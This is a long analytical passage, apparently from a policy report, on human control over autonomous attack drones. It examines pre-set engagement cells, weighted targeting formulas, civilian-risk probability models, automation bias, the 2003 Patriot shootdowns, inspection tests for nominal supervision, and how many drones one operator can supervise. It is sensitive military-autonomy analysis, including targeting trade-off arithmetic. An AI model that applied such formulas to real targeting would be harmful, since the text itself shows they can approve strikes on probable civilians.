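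The Joint Chiefs also make it easier to forbid fire than to permit it. A unit of any size may establish a no-fire area, but usually only a division or higher command may establish a free-fire area. On Carey's map, a platoon could likewise close a cell at once, while only a senior commander could open one. American maps already show which headquarters is responsible for each area and when the area takes effect, and for some areas when it ends. Carey would give every boundary an expiry and add a drone rating.

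Carey's model for choosing a program is Aegis, the air-defence system on American warships. The captain chooses among preset doctrines that allow different amounts of autonomy against different threats, rather than approving every interception. But Carey acknowledges that a ship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has a large crew who can supervise the system. Even so, in 1988 the crew of the Aegis-equipped USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and Boulanin and colleagues describe this as an example of operators trusting an automated system too little. An attack drone without a link has no crew who could make or correct such a mistake.

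### David Omand's weighted checklist

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposes that commanders load drones with priorities as well as limits. His Engelsberg Ideas article *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026, lists the questions a person approving an attack must answer. Is the target legitimate, and how reliable is the intelligence behind that judgement? What military effect would the attack have, how many civilians might it harm, and would that harm be proportionate? Could another method cause less harm, and is there time to wait?

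Omand regards these as trade-offs to which commanders can assign weights. A trained AI system would apply the weights in each case and log them. Omand would hold "the commander who set the weights" accountable for the system's mistakes. A commission he chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could then program autonomous weapons for ground combat to comply with the Geneva Conventions. Advances in AI have since changed his mind, though he still thinks a tethered sea mine in a declared minefield poses a much easier problem than an autonomous weapon in a crowded city.

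Omand doesn't give a formula, but a deliberately crude version would permit an attack if

p × V > k × C

where p is the probability that the target is military, V is the military value of destroying it, C is the expected number of civilian casualties, and k is the weight the commander gives to each casualty. Suppose p is 0.9, V is 10 and C is 0.5. With k set to 10, the comparison is 9 against 5 and the drone attacks. With k set to 20, it is 9 against 10 and the drone holds back. An investigator could see exactly which number decided the matter, which is a real advantage over asking an officer to remember a decision made in three seconds.

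The same formula has a serious flaw, because it can approve an attack on something that is probably civilian. Suppose k is still 20 and C is still 0.5, but the object would be worth 50 if it were military and the software puts the chance of that at only 40 per cent. The comparison is then 20 against 10, so the drone attacks. The law does not let an attacker trade distinction against military value. A lawful version would need a separate and demanding minimum for p that applied however valuable the object was.

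Even well-chosen weights can't correct bad information. If a family is hiding in a cellar and the camera detects nobody, C is close to zero and k hardly matters. The ICRC also objects that judgements about a person's status depend on context that nobody can reduce to numbers. Omand would reply that people under fire make these judgements badly too. Heller (2023) argues that bias, emotion and physical limits distort soldiers' decisions so much that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people do. That is a prediction about future systems, but a commander has to judge the drone available now.

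### The chance that a civilian enters an open cell

Carey's low-risk cells depend on there being no civilians inside, so it helps to estimate how long an empty cell is likely to stay empty. Suppose civilians enter at an average rate of λ per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one enters a cell of A square kilometres during T hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λAT)

At a rate of 0.5 arrivals per square kilometre per hour, a cell of 2 square kilometres that is open for 30 minutes will have 0.5 arrivals on average and a 39 per cent chance of at least one. If it is open for 10 minutes, the chance falls to 15 per cent. To keep the chance below 5 per cent, the commander could open the cell for only about three minutes, which gives a searching drone little time to find a target.

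Not everyone who arrives becomes a casualty. If the drone would mistakenly attack 5 per cent of the people who enter, or hit them along with its real target, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 2.5 per cent in one 30-minute opening but about 92 per cent over 100 openings. An officer who judges each cell separately may find each one acceptable and still accept a total risk that a commander looking at the whole month would reject.

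The formula assumes that the cell is empty when it opens, that people arrive independently of each other and that the arrival rate stays the same. Any of these assumptions may be wrong in a war. Families and bus passengers travel in groups. If the same average number of people came in groups of five, the chance of an arrival during 30 minutes would fall from 39 to about 10 per cent, but each arrival would put five people in danger. During an evacuation, the rate might rise tenfold, to 5 people per square kilometre per hour, and an arrival would be almost certain. The first strike may also bring people into the cell to help the wounded or recover a vehicle.

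The assumption about area can also mislead planners, because people enter a cell by crossing its edge. Dividing a square cell of 2 square kilometres into four equal squares reduces each cell's area to a quarter but its perimeter only to half. If arrivals are proportional to the perimeter, the chance that someone enters one small cell within 30 minutes is about 22 per cent, instead of the 12 per cent that the formula gives. Most arrivals will come along a few roads and paths, so moving a boundary 200 metres to exclude a road may lower that chance more than halving the cell.

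### Can a judgement about a place replace a judgement about a target?

Carey argues that distinction and proportionality are largely judgements about the environment, because they depend on where civilians are and what a strike there would risk. This is convincing for a tank on open ground that civilians left months ago, because the commander who classifies such an area has already settled most of what an operator with live video would check.

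Limits on time, area and target type are a much less convincing substitute for live control when the lawfulness of an attack depends on one object at one moment. An armoured ambulance can have the same hull as a troop carrier, and a commander who approved attacks on armoured vehicles in an empty field has not judged that ambulance. Tank crews can also surrender in an area that contains no civilians. A correct decision about the area can therefore still lead to an unlawful attack, so Sari wants someone or something to confirm the particular object.

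The ICRC thinks only strict limits can allow a user to be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. It also warns that instructions given beforehand "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues until impact. If another weapon would let a person intervene and is practical to use, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to choose it. At short range, this would often favour a fibre-optic drone over an unsupervised drone with a preloaded map.

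Other researchers are more open to relying on limits set in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think that milder forms of human control might be enough for certain defensive weapons and in some very limited operating environments. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a weapon used only against equipment might not need live supervision in narrow circumstances, if the other controls make its effects predictable enough. SIPRI (2023) found it unclear how to interpret the legal requirement to attack a "specific military objective" when a weapon works from a preprogrammed description of its targets.

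*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defends using such limits in place of live control by comparing this with how officers already lead people. Under mission command, an officer explains the purpose of an operation, sets its constraints and risk threshold, and trusts subordinates to decide the details. The paper argues that humans should similarly move from controlling robots to commanding them. But a drone given only an area, a time limit and a target type will continue its mission even if there is a school in a supposedly empty area, where a lieutenant who found the school could recognise that the order no longer fits its purpose.

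Unlike live control, engagement limits can restrain an operator who wants to commit a crime. The Russian operators who attacked civilians in Kherson had working video and could control their drones, but this did not protect the civilians. A no-fire boundary over the city, enforced on board the drones and locked by a higher headquarters, would have stopped many of those attacks. This works only if the headquarters wants to stop them, and the Commission of Inquiry found no sign that the Russian authorities did.

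### Old intelligence and moving fronts

The risk to civilians depends on the time since somebody last observed the cell, not the time since it opened. Suppose planners find a 2-square-kilometre cell empty at noon and open it from 14:00 to 14:30. If people enter at a rate of 0.5 per square kilometre per hour, the chance that somebody has entered by 14:30 is about 92 per cent. Counting only from 14:00 would give 39 per cent. Some of those people will have left again, but the expiry time printed on the map would still make the cell look much safer than it is. A useful map would show both when somebody last observed each cell and when its designation ends.

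Carey replies that getting designations right and keeping them right is "the real work", and that military staffs already gather the necessary intelligence. He also expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time. Better classification helps only drones that are still on the ground or can receive a new map in flight. A drone that is out of contact will use the old map until its designation expires. The only protection against an outdated map is then a short period of validity, which also means the unit can attack fewer targets.

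Moving front lines make the problem harder. Fillman and DeFore report that, at the start of past large-scale operations, American headquarters may have updated their airspace orders up to 12 times a day. They also report that the main planning system dated from 2001 and used a message format that had not changed since 2004, so it could not carry the newer code for a kill box. Doctrine writers assumed in 2005 that the system would be updated with their changes and discovered only in 2020 that it had not been. Tests in 2021 confirmed that staff still had to track the status of kill boxes by hand.

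Those were old systems for aircraft whose crews had radios, and a new system designed for drones could be much faster. To prepare for troop movements, the Joint Chiefs recommend distributing a series of possible fire-coordination lines in advance, so that a commander can switch between them quickly. A drone could likewise carry several maps and change from one to the next at set times. However, if an advance stalls or moves too fast, the drone may open a cell that friendly troops have already entered. It would be safer for the drone to close cells automatically at set times but require a fresh message before opening one.

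### Pressure to widen the cells

Small cells with short periods of validity require many decisions. Carey quotes a Ukrainian commander's description of a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front in which drones make movement close to suicidal. Along 100 kilometres of front, the enemy's side of that zone covers 2,500 square kilometres, or 1,250 cells of 2 square kilometres. Renewing all of them every 30 minutes would take 60,000 decisions a day. Opening only one cell in twenty would still take 3,000. At two minutes each, which is little time to establish that nobody lives in a cell, those 3,000 decisions would keep about four officers busy around the clock.

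The easiest way to reduce the work is to draw larger cells and leave them open for longer. Units will also want larger cells whenever a drone flies past a good target just outside a boundary. But if an officer opens 20 square kilometres when targets are expected in only 2, the chance that a civilian arrives within half an hour rises from 39 to 99 per cent. At the extreme, a whole district becomes one cell, much like the "red zone" in which Russian channels declared all transport a legitimate target.

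Carey's defence is that each boundary has an author, so anyone who widens a cell leaves evidence of it. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) similarly argues that audit trails supply the evidence needed to hold a commander to account and do not excuse the commander. This is a good reason to keep such records, but the records will restrain commanders only if somebody outside the unit reads them and can punish what they find. A higher headquarters could set a fixed maximum size and duration, which would work even when nobody investigates.

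### The comparison with minefields

Both sides of the argument cite minefields as a precedent. Carey lists declared minefields as one way commanders already turn a judgement about a place into a binding limit on weapons. The ICRC regards mines as crude autonomous weapons, because a person or vehicle sets them off without anyone deciding to attack at that moment, and sees their history as a warning.

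Governments first tried to make mines acceptable by restricting them. In 1907 they agreed rules for contact mines at sea, some of which required a mine to become harmless once its user lost control of it. A 1980 protocol regulated landmines, and in 1996 governments strengthened it by requiring fencing and monitoring and by limiting how long some mines stay active. By 1997 a large majority of states had decided that such measures were not enough for mines set off by people, and they banned those mines. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful, with restrictions.

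Supporters of Carey's map can reply that a drone searches for minutes, while a mine may stay active for decades, and that a drone can at least try to distinguish a tank from a tractor. These differences make a drone that attacks only armoured vehicles during a ten-minute period far less dangerous than an old minefield, provided it doesn't leave an unexploded warhead behind. The history of mines also supports treating weapons that target people more strictly than those that target equipment, as the ICRC recommends.

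However, a drone's cell, the area where it may attack for a set time, gives civilians less warning than a properly marked minefield. A farmer who sees a fence and a warning sign can stay out of a minefield, but nobody on the ground can see a cell's edges or know when it opens. An army could broadcast this information to warn civilians, but enemy drivers would also learn which fields to avoid and for how long.

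## Telling real approval from nominal supervision

Limits loaded before launch don't require anyone to follow the attack. If a commander keeps a person involved during the flight, that person usually either approves each attack before it begins or watches the weapon and vetoes any attack that looks wrong. Either role can be nominal. Approval adds very little if the operator accepts every target the software marks, and a supervisor can't stop an attack if the abort command doesn't reach the drone.

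### From approving attacks to vetoing them

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the engineering term "human in the loop" in a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a person in the loop and those without. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told senators that the armed forces had to move from a human in the loop to an intermediate arrangement, a human on the loop, so that they could decide "at the speed of relevance". A year later Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said the military still had no authority to take the human out of the loop. By February 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop for every autonomous decision.

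O'Shaughnessy and Pelini both worked on air defence, where defenders must act before the enemy's missile or drone arrives. A drone attack on a parked truck is seldom that urgent, so the argument from speed is much weaker there.

Replacing approval with a veto also means that a weapon attacks, rather than holds back, when it receives no response from the operator. It does so whether the operator agreed with the attack, was busy with another drone or had lost the link.

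A veto also needs the link for longer than approval does. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second locks on 500 metres from its target, a jammer cuts its uplink at 300 metres, and the signal delay is 2.5 seconds. The uplink lasts for 8 seconds after lock, so the operator has only 5.5 seconds of the 20-second attack in which a veto can still work. After that, the operator can no longer stop the attack, and a system that had a human on the loop has the human out of the loop.

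A drone that stopped by default when it lost its signal would keep the person's authority intact, but requiring a continuous signal to carry on is closer to continuous approval than to a veto. An army that responds to jamming by moving its operators from approving to supervising has therefore given them a job that jamming disrupts more than their old one.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should drop terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car but on the loop for keeping a distance from the car in front. DiNapoli's more serious complaint is that the terms set no minimum quality for the person's involvement, so an operator who studies a target for five minutes and one who taps a box after half a second are both "in the loop".

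### Carey's three conditions

Michael Carey proposed the map of time-limited cells because he thinks approval of individual attacks has failed. In his article for the Lieber Institute, he argues that approving each attack requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. He believes the war in Ukraine has undermined all three, and calls the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead".

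Carey points out that jamming often breaks the link, so the human contribution ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. He also argues that operators lack time and attention, citing operators who report that attacks come faster than they can meaningfully review them, and Ukraine's plans for fewer operators to supervise more aircraft. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that a shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure on operators in a Ukrainian unit that puts a whole raid under one operator. Carey accepts that fibre-optic drones and quieter areas still allow deliberate approval, but he objects to making approval the main safeguard.

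His evidence about the link supports a narrower conclusion than he draws, because a pilot who locks onto a truck before jamming starts has already approved that attack.

Carey is more persuasive about time and attention, at least when software proposes the targets. An FPV pilot who has searched a road for ten minutes has had time to think about what is on it, whereas an operator who first sees a vehicle when the software draws a square around it may have only seconds. Carey gives no figures for how often operators have so little time.

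He also claims that approval under such conditions is worse than no safeguard, because it amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". This can't be true in every case, since a hurried operator who catches one wrong target in ten still prevents some deaths. Hurried approval does harm if commanders trust it and relax other precautions, for example by allowing attacks over a larger area or accepting less accurate software.

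The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* proposes keeping human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions and letting software fire under supervision in urgent defence. Its example is Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. During a mass attack, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than it prevents. That reasoning doesn't apply to a drone hunting trucks, because a truck that escapes can usually be attacked later.

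### What Ukraine and Britain say officially

Ukraine's defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. The article also says the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons.

Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian report, gives a stricter version of the rule. Sources at defence companies said Ukraine bans AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, this would forbid the terminal guidance that Ukrainian FPV drones routinely use. The rule more probably concerns who verifies the target, but the ministry did not answer questions about the current legal position. A drone maker also said the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rules. An inspector should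 therefore ask to see the rule in writing.

Other Ukrainian statements point towards less human involvement. In June 2026 the caption of a picture supplied by the defence ministry listed "automated target detection and engagement" among the advantages of its mid-range drones (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, 2026). In the same month Fedorov, then defence minister, predicted cheap drones that would search for targets and destroy them (dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*). In a submission to the United Nations, however, Ukraine listed weapons that operate without human intervention, and excessive reliance on AI, among the main risks of military AI.

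Fedorov also announced an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of an engagement, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The operator selects the target with one click, and the drone guides itself to it. The percentage is a poor measure of human control, because the one remaining step is the choice of target. A weapon that automated only half the steps, including the choice of target, would leave people less control. One click may be enough human control if the operator has good reason to believe that the object is a Russian drone.

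Britain's position on human involvement contains an unresolved tension. A 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and in 2024 the government told the United Nations that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But in May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop and that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that Carns considered this consistent with existing policy.

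Carey calls Carns's statement a contradiction, though it could also be read as a rule with an exception for emergencies. Carns justified the exception by saying that adversaries won't care about keeping a human in the loop. That would be true in almost any war Britain might fight, so the exception could easily become normal practice.

Under the policy, "context-appropriate" involvement could mean approving each attack or loading a map that morning. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims were "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Hepworth and colleagues note that the Geneva talks have similarly moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Flexible wording makes agreement easier, but inspectors can't measure compliance with it.

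Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may come to see removing the human as a practical necessity and may do it before policy permits. The article says the Pentagon should specify when commanders may do this, especially under jamming.

### Control as manufacturers advertise it

Bode and Watts provide the most systematic evidence on whether a person's role is real. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired, and wrote case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

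Manufacturers advertised most of the munitions as having a human in the loop, meaning that the operator authorises each strike, follows the munition over a two-way link and can call off the attack. But the system may already have designated the target that the operator authorises. Bode and Watts conclude that sensor-based targeting, together with longer flights over larger areas, potentially makes human control over particular attacks "more nominal than meaningful".

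The word "potentially" is needed because nobody can tell from public material how long an operator looked at a target or how often operators refused one. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the lack of data severely limits conclusions about the quality of control, and they ask governments to publish more about that control, including how they train operators. Their catalogue also predates the mass use of recognition software in Ukraine. They found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

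Bode and Watts have much the same worry about empty approvals as Carey, but they want governments to keep and strengthen direct human assessment of each target during the attack. They would restrict the weapons so that a person can still make the decision then, whereas Carey would move it to an earlier stage, where he thinks people can still deliberate.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence provides the best-documented failures of human supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Both batteries had crews who could have prevented the launches.

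On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that training had focused on recognising threats and neglected false alarms. The battery lacked its own full communications equipment, so its crew saw less of the air traffic than they should have.

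On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the system had showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, intending to wait before firing. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew didn't use their veto in time because they didn't realise they needed to.

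In the first case a person approved a mistaken classification, and in the second nobody stopped one. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one sortie in a thousand as a missile, there would have been about 41 false alarms, more than four for every missile engaged.

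Patriot crews had some advantages over a drone operator. They sat next to their equipment, had no radio link to lose, and had trained for the task. But their screens showed symbols instead of pictures of the aircraft, so they had little basis for challenging the software. A drone operator looking at a labelled square around a few blurred pixels is in a similar position.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on a wrong suggestion, such as a tractor labelled as a tank, or to overlook something, such as a child beside a correctly labelled tank, because the machine didn't flag it.

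*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested the first kind in two experiments. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of them from memory and decided whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants could change their answer. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, and their final answers only about half the time.

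The robot's advice was worthless, so every reversal was a response to disagreement alone. If someone who is right 70 per cent of the time gives way in two out of three disagreements, regardless of who is right, the final answer in those cases is correct with probability

0.7 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.43

That is worse than tossing a coin. However, the participants were not soldiers, and they had to rely on memory because the marked pictures had disappeared. An operator with a clear live picture would probably give way less often, so the experiment is a better model of an operator who has had one brief look.

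Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, with or without advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting of AI without making them better at spotting its errors.

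*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, warns that the average officer may lack the training to understand the technical risks of AI, and that pressure to decide faster could lead officers to delegate decisions even to systems they know make errors. It also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can therefore make the person a weaker check, although total errors may still fall. Suppose the software's error rate drops from 10 to 2 per cent while the share of errors the operator catches drops from 60 to 10 per cent. Wrong approvals fall from 4 to 1.8 per cent of proposals, but safety then depends almost entirely on the software, and the operator would be of little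 help if the software's accuracy suddenly dropped in snow.

Filtering out false targets can also make the person's task harder, because the ones that get through are likely to be more convincing. Ukraine's deputy commander-in-chief said the country's systems now remove up to half of the false targets in sensor data, according to Ukrinform's *Battlefield future depends on full system integration and decision automation*.

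The clearest recent wartime warning concerns target planning rather than drone operation. After the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at the responsible command had relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System, which helps select targets. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes this account and adds that the manufacturer, Palantir, has since given Maven a function to look for errors that human review may have missed. This function may catch outdated information, but staff could also rely too much on its output.

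Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators face constant pressure to defer to AI. He said that everybody is happy when an operator rightly agrees with the software, and that rightly disagreeing changes nothing. Hoskins overstates the second point, since a correct refusal may save someone's life. But a refused attack leaves no wreckage to examine, so the operator may never be able to prove the refusal was correct.

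### Five tests for an inspector

An inspector can't observe an operator's judgement directly, but can measure the conditions for it and some of its results. None of the five measures below is conclusive alone, because each warning sign can have a harmless explanation.

| What to check | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per decision | Many approvals within a second or two | The operator had already watched the target for minutes |
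| Information beyond the software's label | Only a square, a class and a score | Another crew had confirmed the target by radio |
| Share of proposals rejected | Close to zero, especially when busy | The software is very accurate in that area |
| Consequences of refusing | Reprimands, lost status or repeated questioning | The refusals broke clear orders without good reason |
| Vetoes used in time | None in hundreds of attacks | Nothing happened that called for one |

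The time for each decision should run from the moment the target first appeared on the operator's screen, not from when the software drew a square around it. Averages can hide very fast approvals. If nine approvals take one second each and the tenth takes 91, the average is still ten seconds. The inspector should therefore look at the fastest approvals and at the busiest hours.

The inspector needs to know how many people check the proposals, because a large number of proposals doesn't by itself prove that people are approving them blindly. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers platform, which analyses drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Checking each for 30 seconds would take 100 hours, which three people could share in a 40-hour week. At five minutes each, it would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working the same week.

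The inspector can test the information on the screen by removing the software's label from recorded cases and asking trained operators what they see. If they can't tell a military truck from a civilian one, the original operator was probably relying on the label. The Cipher Brief recommends showing reasons and confidence scores with each proposal. These help an operator decide where to look, but they come from the same software, so they can't independently confirm the target.

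The rejection rate means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the operators reject five, they have caught at most 10 per cent of the errors. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning and regularly auditing how often people overrule the system. A low overrule rate could also mean that the software makes very few errors. The inspector can settle this in a simulator by inserting wrong targets and counting how many the operators catch. Twenty inserted targets would give only a rough estimate for one operator, so a unit would need several hundred across its crews.

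An inspector needs interviews as well as records to find out whether operators are penalised for refusing a target. A unit that never formally punishes refusals may still rank its pilots by hits, or require a written explanation for every refusal but none for an approval. The inspector can compare what happened to operators after they refused a target with what happened after they approved a wrong one.

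The last test is whether anyone has ever stopped an attack that the drone had already begun. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) call passive monitoring "insufficient" and want fixed points at which a person must intervene or review. A record of vetoes shows whether supervision is more than monitoring if it includes how much time was left before impact and whether the drone broke off the attack. The case of the FPV pilot who turned away from a surrendering soldier would be evidence only about manually flown drones.

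If a unit has no such cases, the inspector can arrange an exercise in which a person or vehicle unexpectedly appears near a dummy target. Suppose the operator takes 2 seconds to notice and decide, the signal delay is 2.5 seconds and the drone needs 2 seconds to turn away. At 25 metres a second, the drone covers about 160 metres in those 6.5 seconds, so the operator could not stop the attack if the person or vehicle first became visible when the drone was closer than that.

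## Working out how many drones one person can supervise

An operator can call off an attack in time only if they are looking at the right drone when something goes wrong. This is easy with one drone, but an operator responsible for ten may be studying a truck on one screen while a child walks into the picture on another. Engineers use the term *fan-out* for the number of drones one operator can handle at once without neglecting any of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) traces the measure to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003, and cites an earlier finding that one operator could command between eight and twelve robots. Such figures depend heavily on what the operator has to do for each robot.

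### Neglect time, interaction time and waiting time

*Neglect time* is how long a drone can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to restore that level, including the time it takes to understand the problem. For drones that are all alike and work independently,

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. By the time the operator has spent 15 seconds on each of the five drones, 75 seconds have passed and the first one needs attention again.

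This leaves the operator no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies, one of them by Cummings and Guerlain, in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. With that limit, the operator in the example could supervise three drones instead of five.

The formula also assumes that every drone gets attention the moment it needs it. In practice there is *waiting time*, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add it to the interaction time:

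fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding 15 seconds of waiting lowers the result for the same drones to 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell meant even this figure as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones one person could really control.

### When requests arrive together

Both formulas use averages, so they overstate how many attack drones one person can supervise. Suppose a drone flies by itself for ten minutes, finds a vehicle and needs a 10-second review. Its fan-out without waiting is 600/10 + 1 = 61. But if only ten such drones find targets within the same 20 seconds, the operator can finish two reviews in that time, leaving eight targets waiting. If the drones need approval, the operator finishes the last review about 100 seconds after the first request, by which time a moving vehicle may be more than a kilometre away. If the drones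 attack unless somebody vetoes them, most of the attacks may be over before the operator has reviewed the targets.

Requests bunch together because a unit launches its drones at about the same time, the drones fly at the same speed, and a convoy comes into view of several cameras at once. Armies also send drones together on purpose because defenders can deal with only so many at a time, but the drones' own operator has the same limitation.

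*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates from trials with a single robot that ten robots would take up between 9 and 31 per cent of one operator's time, depending on the task. It warns that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". If the robots needed help independently of each other, two or more would need it at once less than 4 per cent of the time, even on the most demanding task. Ten drones searching the same road would not need help independently, so an average workload of 31 per cent would not show that one person could supervise them.

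A late decision also matters more in an attack than in most robot work. An inspection drone that waits for its operator loses some time, but an attack drone may hit its target before its supervisor makes a decision.

One safeguard is to let the evidence for an attack expire. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulation in which a team of drones and ground robots needs a supervisor's approval before starting a mission against an intruder, and a confirmed threat remains valid only for a set time. The mission went ahead in every run when the supervisor decided immediately or after 5 or 10 seconds, but in none when the decision took 20 seconds. With those settings, an operator who received several requests at once and spent 10 seconds reviewing each would approve only the first in time. The unit would miss some attacks, but no drone would act on an approval for a threat its sensors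 no longer confirmed.

### Cummings and Mitchell's experiment

Cummings and Mitchell tested their idea on 12 people, mostly officers or trainee officers. Nine had flying experience, but none had operated military drones. In two half-hour sessions, each person supervised four simulated aircraft that had orders to destroy air-defence targets. One session contained 7 events that required a change of plan, and the other contained 13.

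The aircraft flew themselves. The software came in four versions, and three people used each one. The simplest listed the schedule in a table, and another drew it as a timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. The most automated version kept the human on the loop, arming and firing automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Failing to notice that an aircraft needed attention caused an average of 264 seconds of delay, compared with 35 seconds from queues. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting times from the busier session, the number of aircraft that one person could theoretically control fell by between 36 and 67 per cent. An estimate of ten aircraft would drop to about six at best and three at worst. The number fell by 36 per cent even with the version that fired by itself, which left the operator much less to do.

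The people who received suggestions struggled most in the busy session. They focused so much on improving the future schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed them then. A drone unit could easily cause the same problem by adding a helpful planning tool to a screen that already takes up too much of the operator's attention.

Each version had only three participants, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Participants also did not have to decide from a picture whether a vehicle was military, because planners had already assigned the targets. The rules allowed an aircraft to fire when it was armed and over the right target within a set period. An operator who has to examine an unfamiliar truck would need longer, but would have 20 seconds rather than 30 with an FPV drone that locks on from 500 metres.

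### The OFFSET field trials

The largest real swarm in the published research comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" after studying the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base.

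Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped to develop the system and worked on the project since 2017, so they were not typical operators. During one two-hour shift, a single commander used 103 different vehicles. At least 12 of these were simulated, and the rest were small drones and ground robots.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town in miniature. After starting a prepared plan, the commander gave orders, such as to survey a particular building, and software usually chose which vehicles to send and how they would get there. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments, according to Oregon State University.

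The organisers put up printed codes to represent fighters, civilians, explosives and other objects, and the robots' software read each code and looked up its meaning, so nobody had to judge targets from a camera picture. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes and give the commander more work. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles were often out of contact.

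The trials therefore show that one person can steer about 100 uncrewed vehicles, but steering a swarm is a different job from judging each attack. Ordering drones to survey a building takes one decision, whether the order sends two or twenty, but twenty attacks on separate vehicles require somebody to look at each target and its surroundings. Software that plans routes well doesn't shorten that checking.

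Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload with a microphone, a noise meter and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Software converted the readings into a workload estimate every five seconds, with 60 or more out of 100 meaning overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and tiredness about every ten minutes. Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) were in the overload range.

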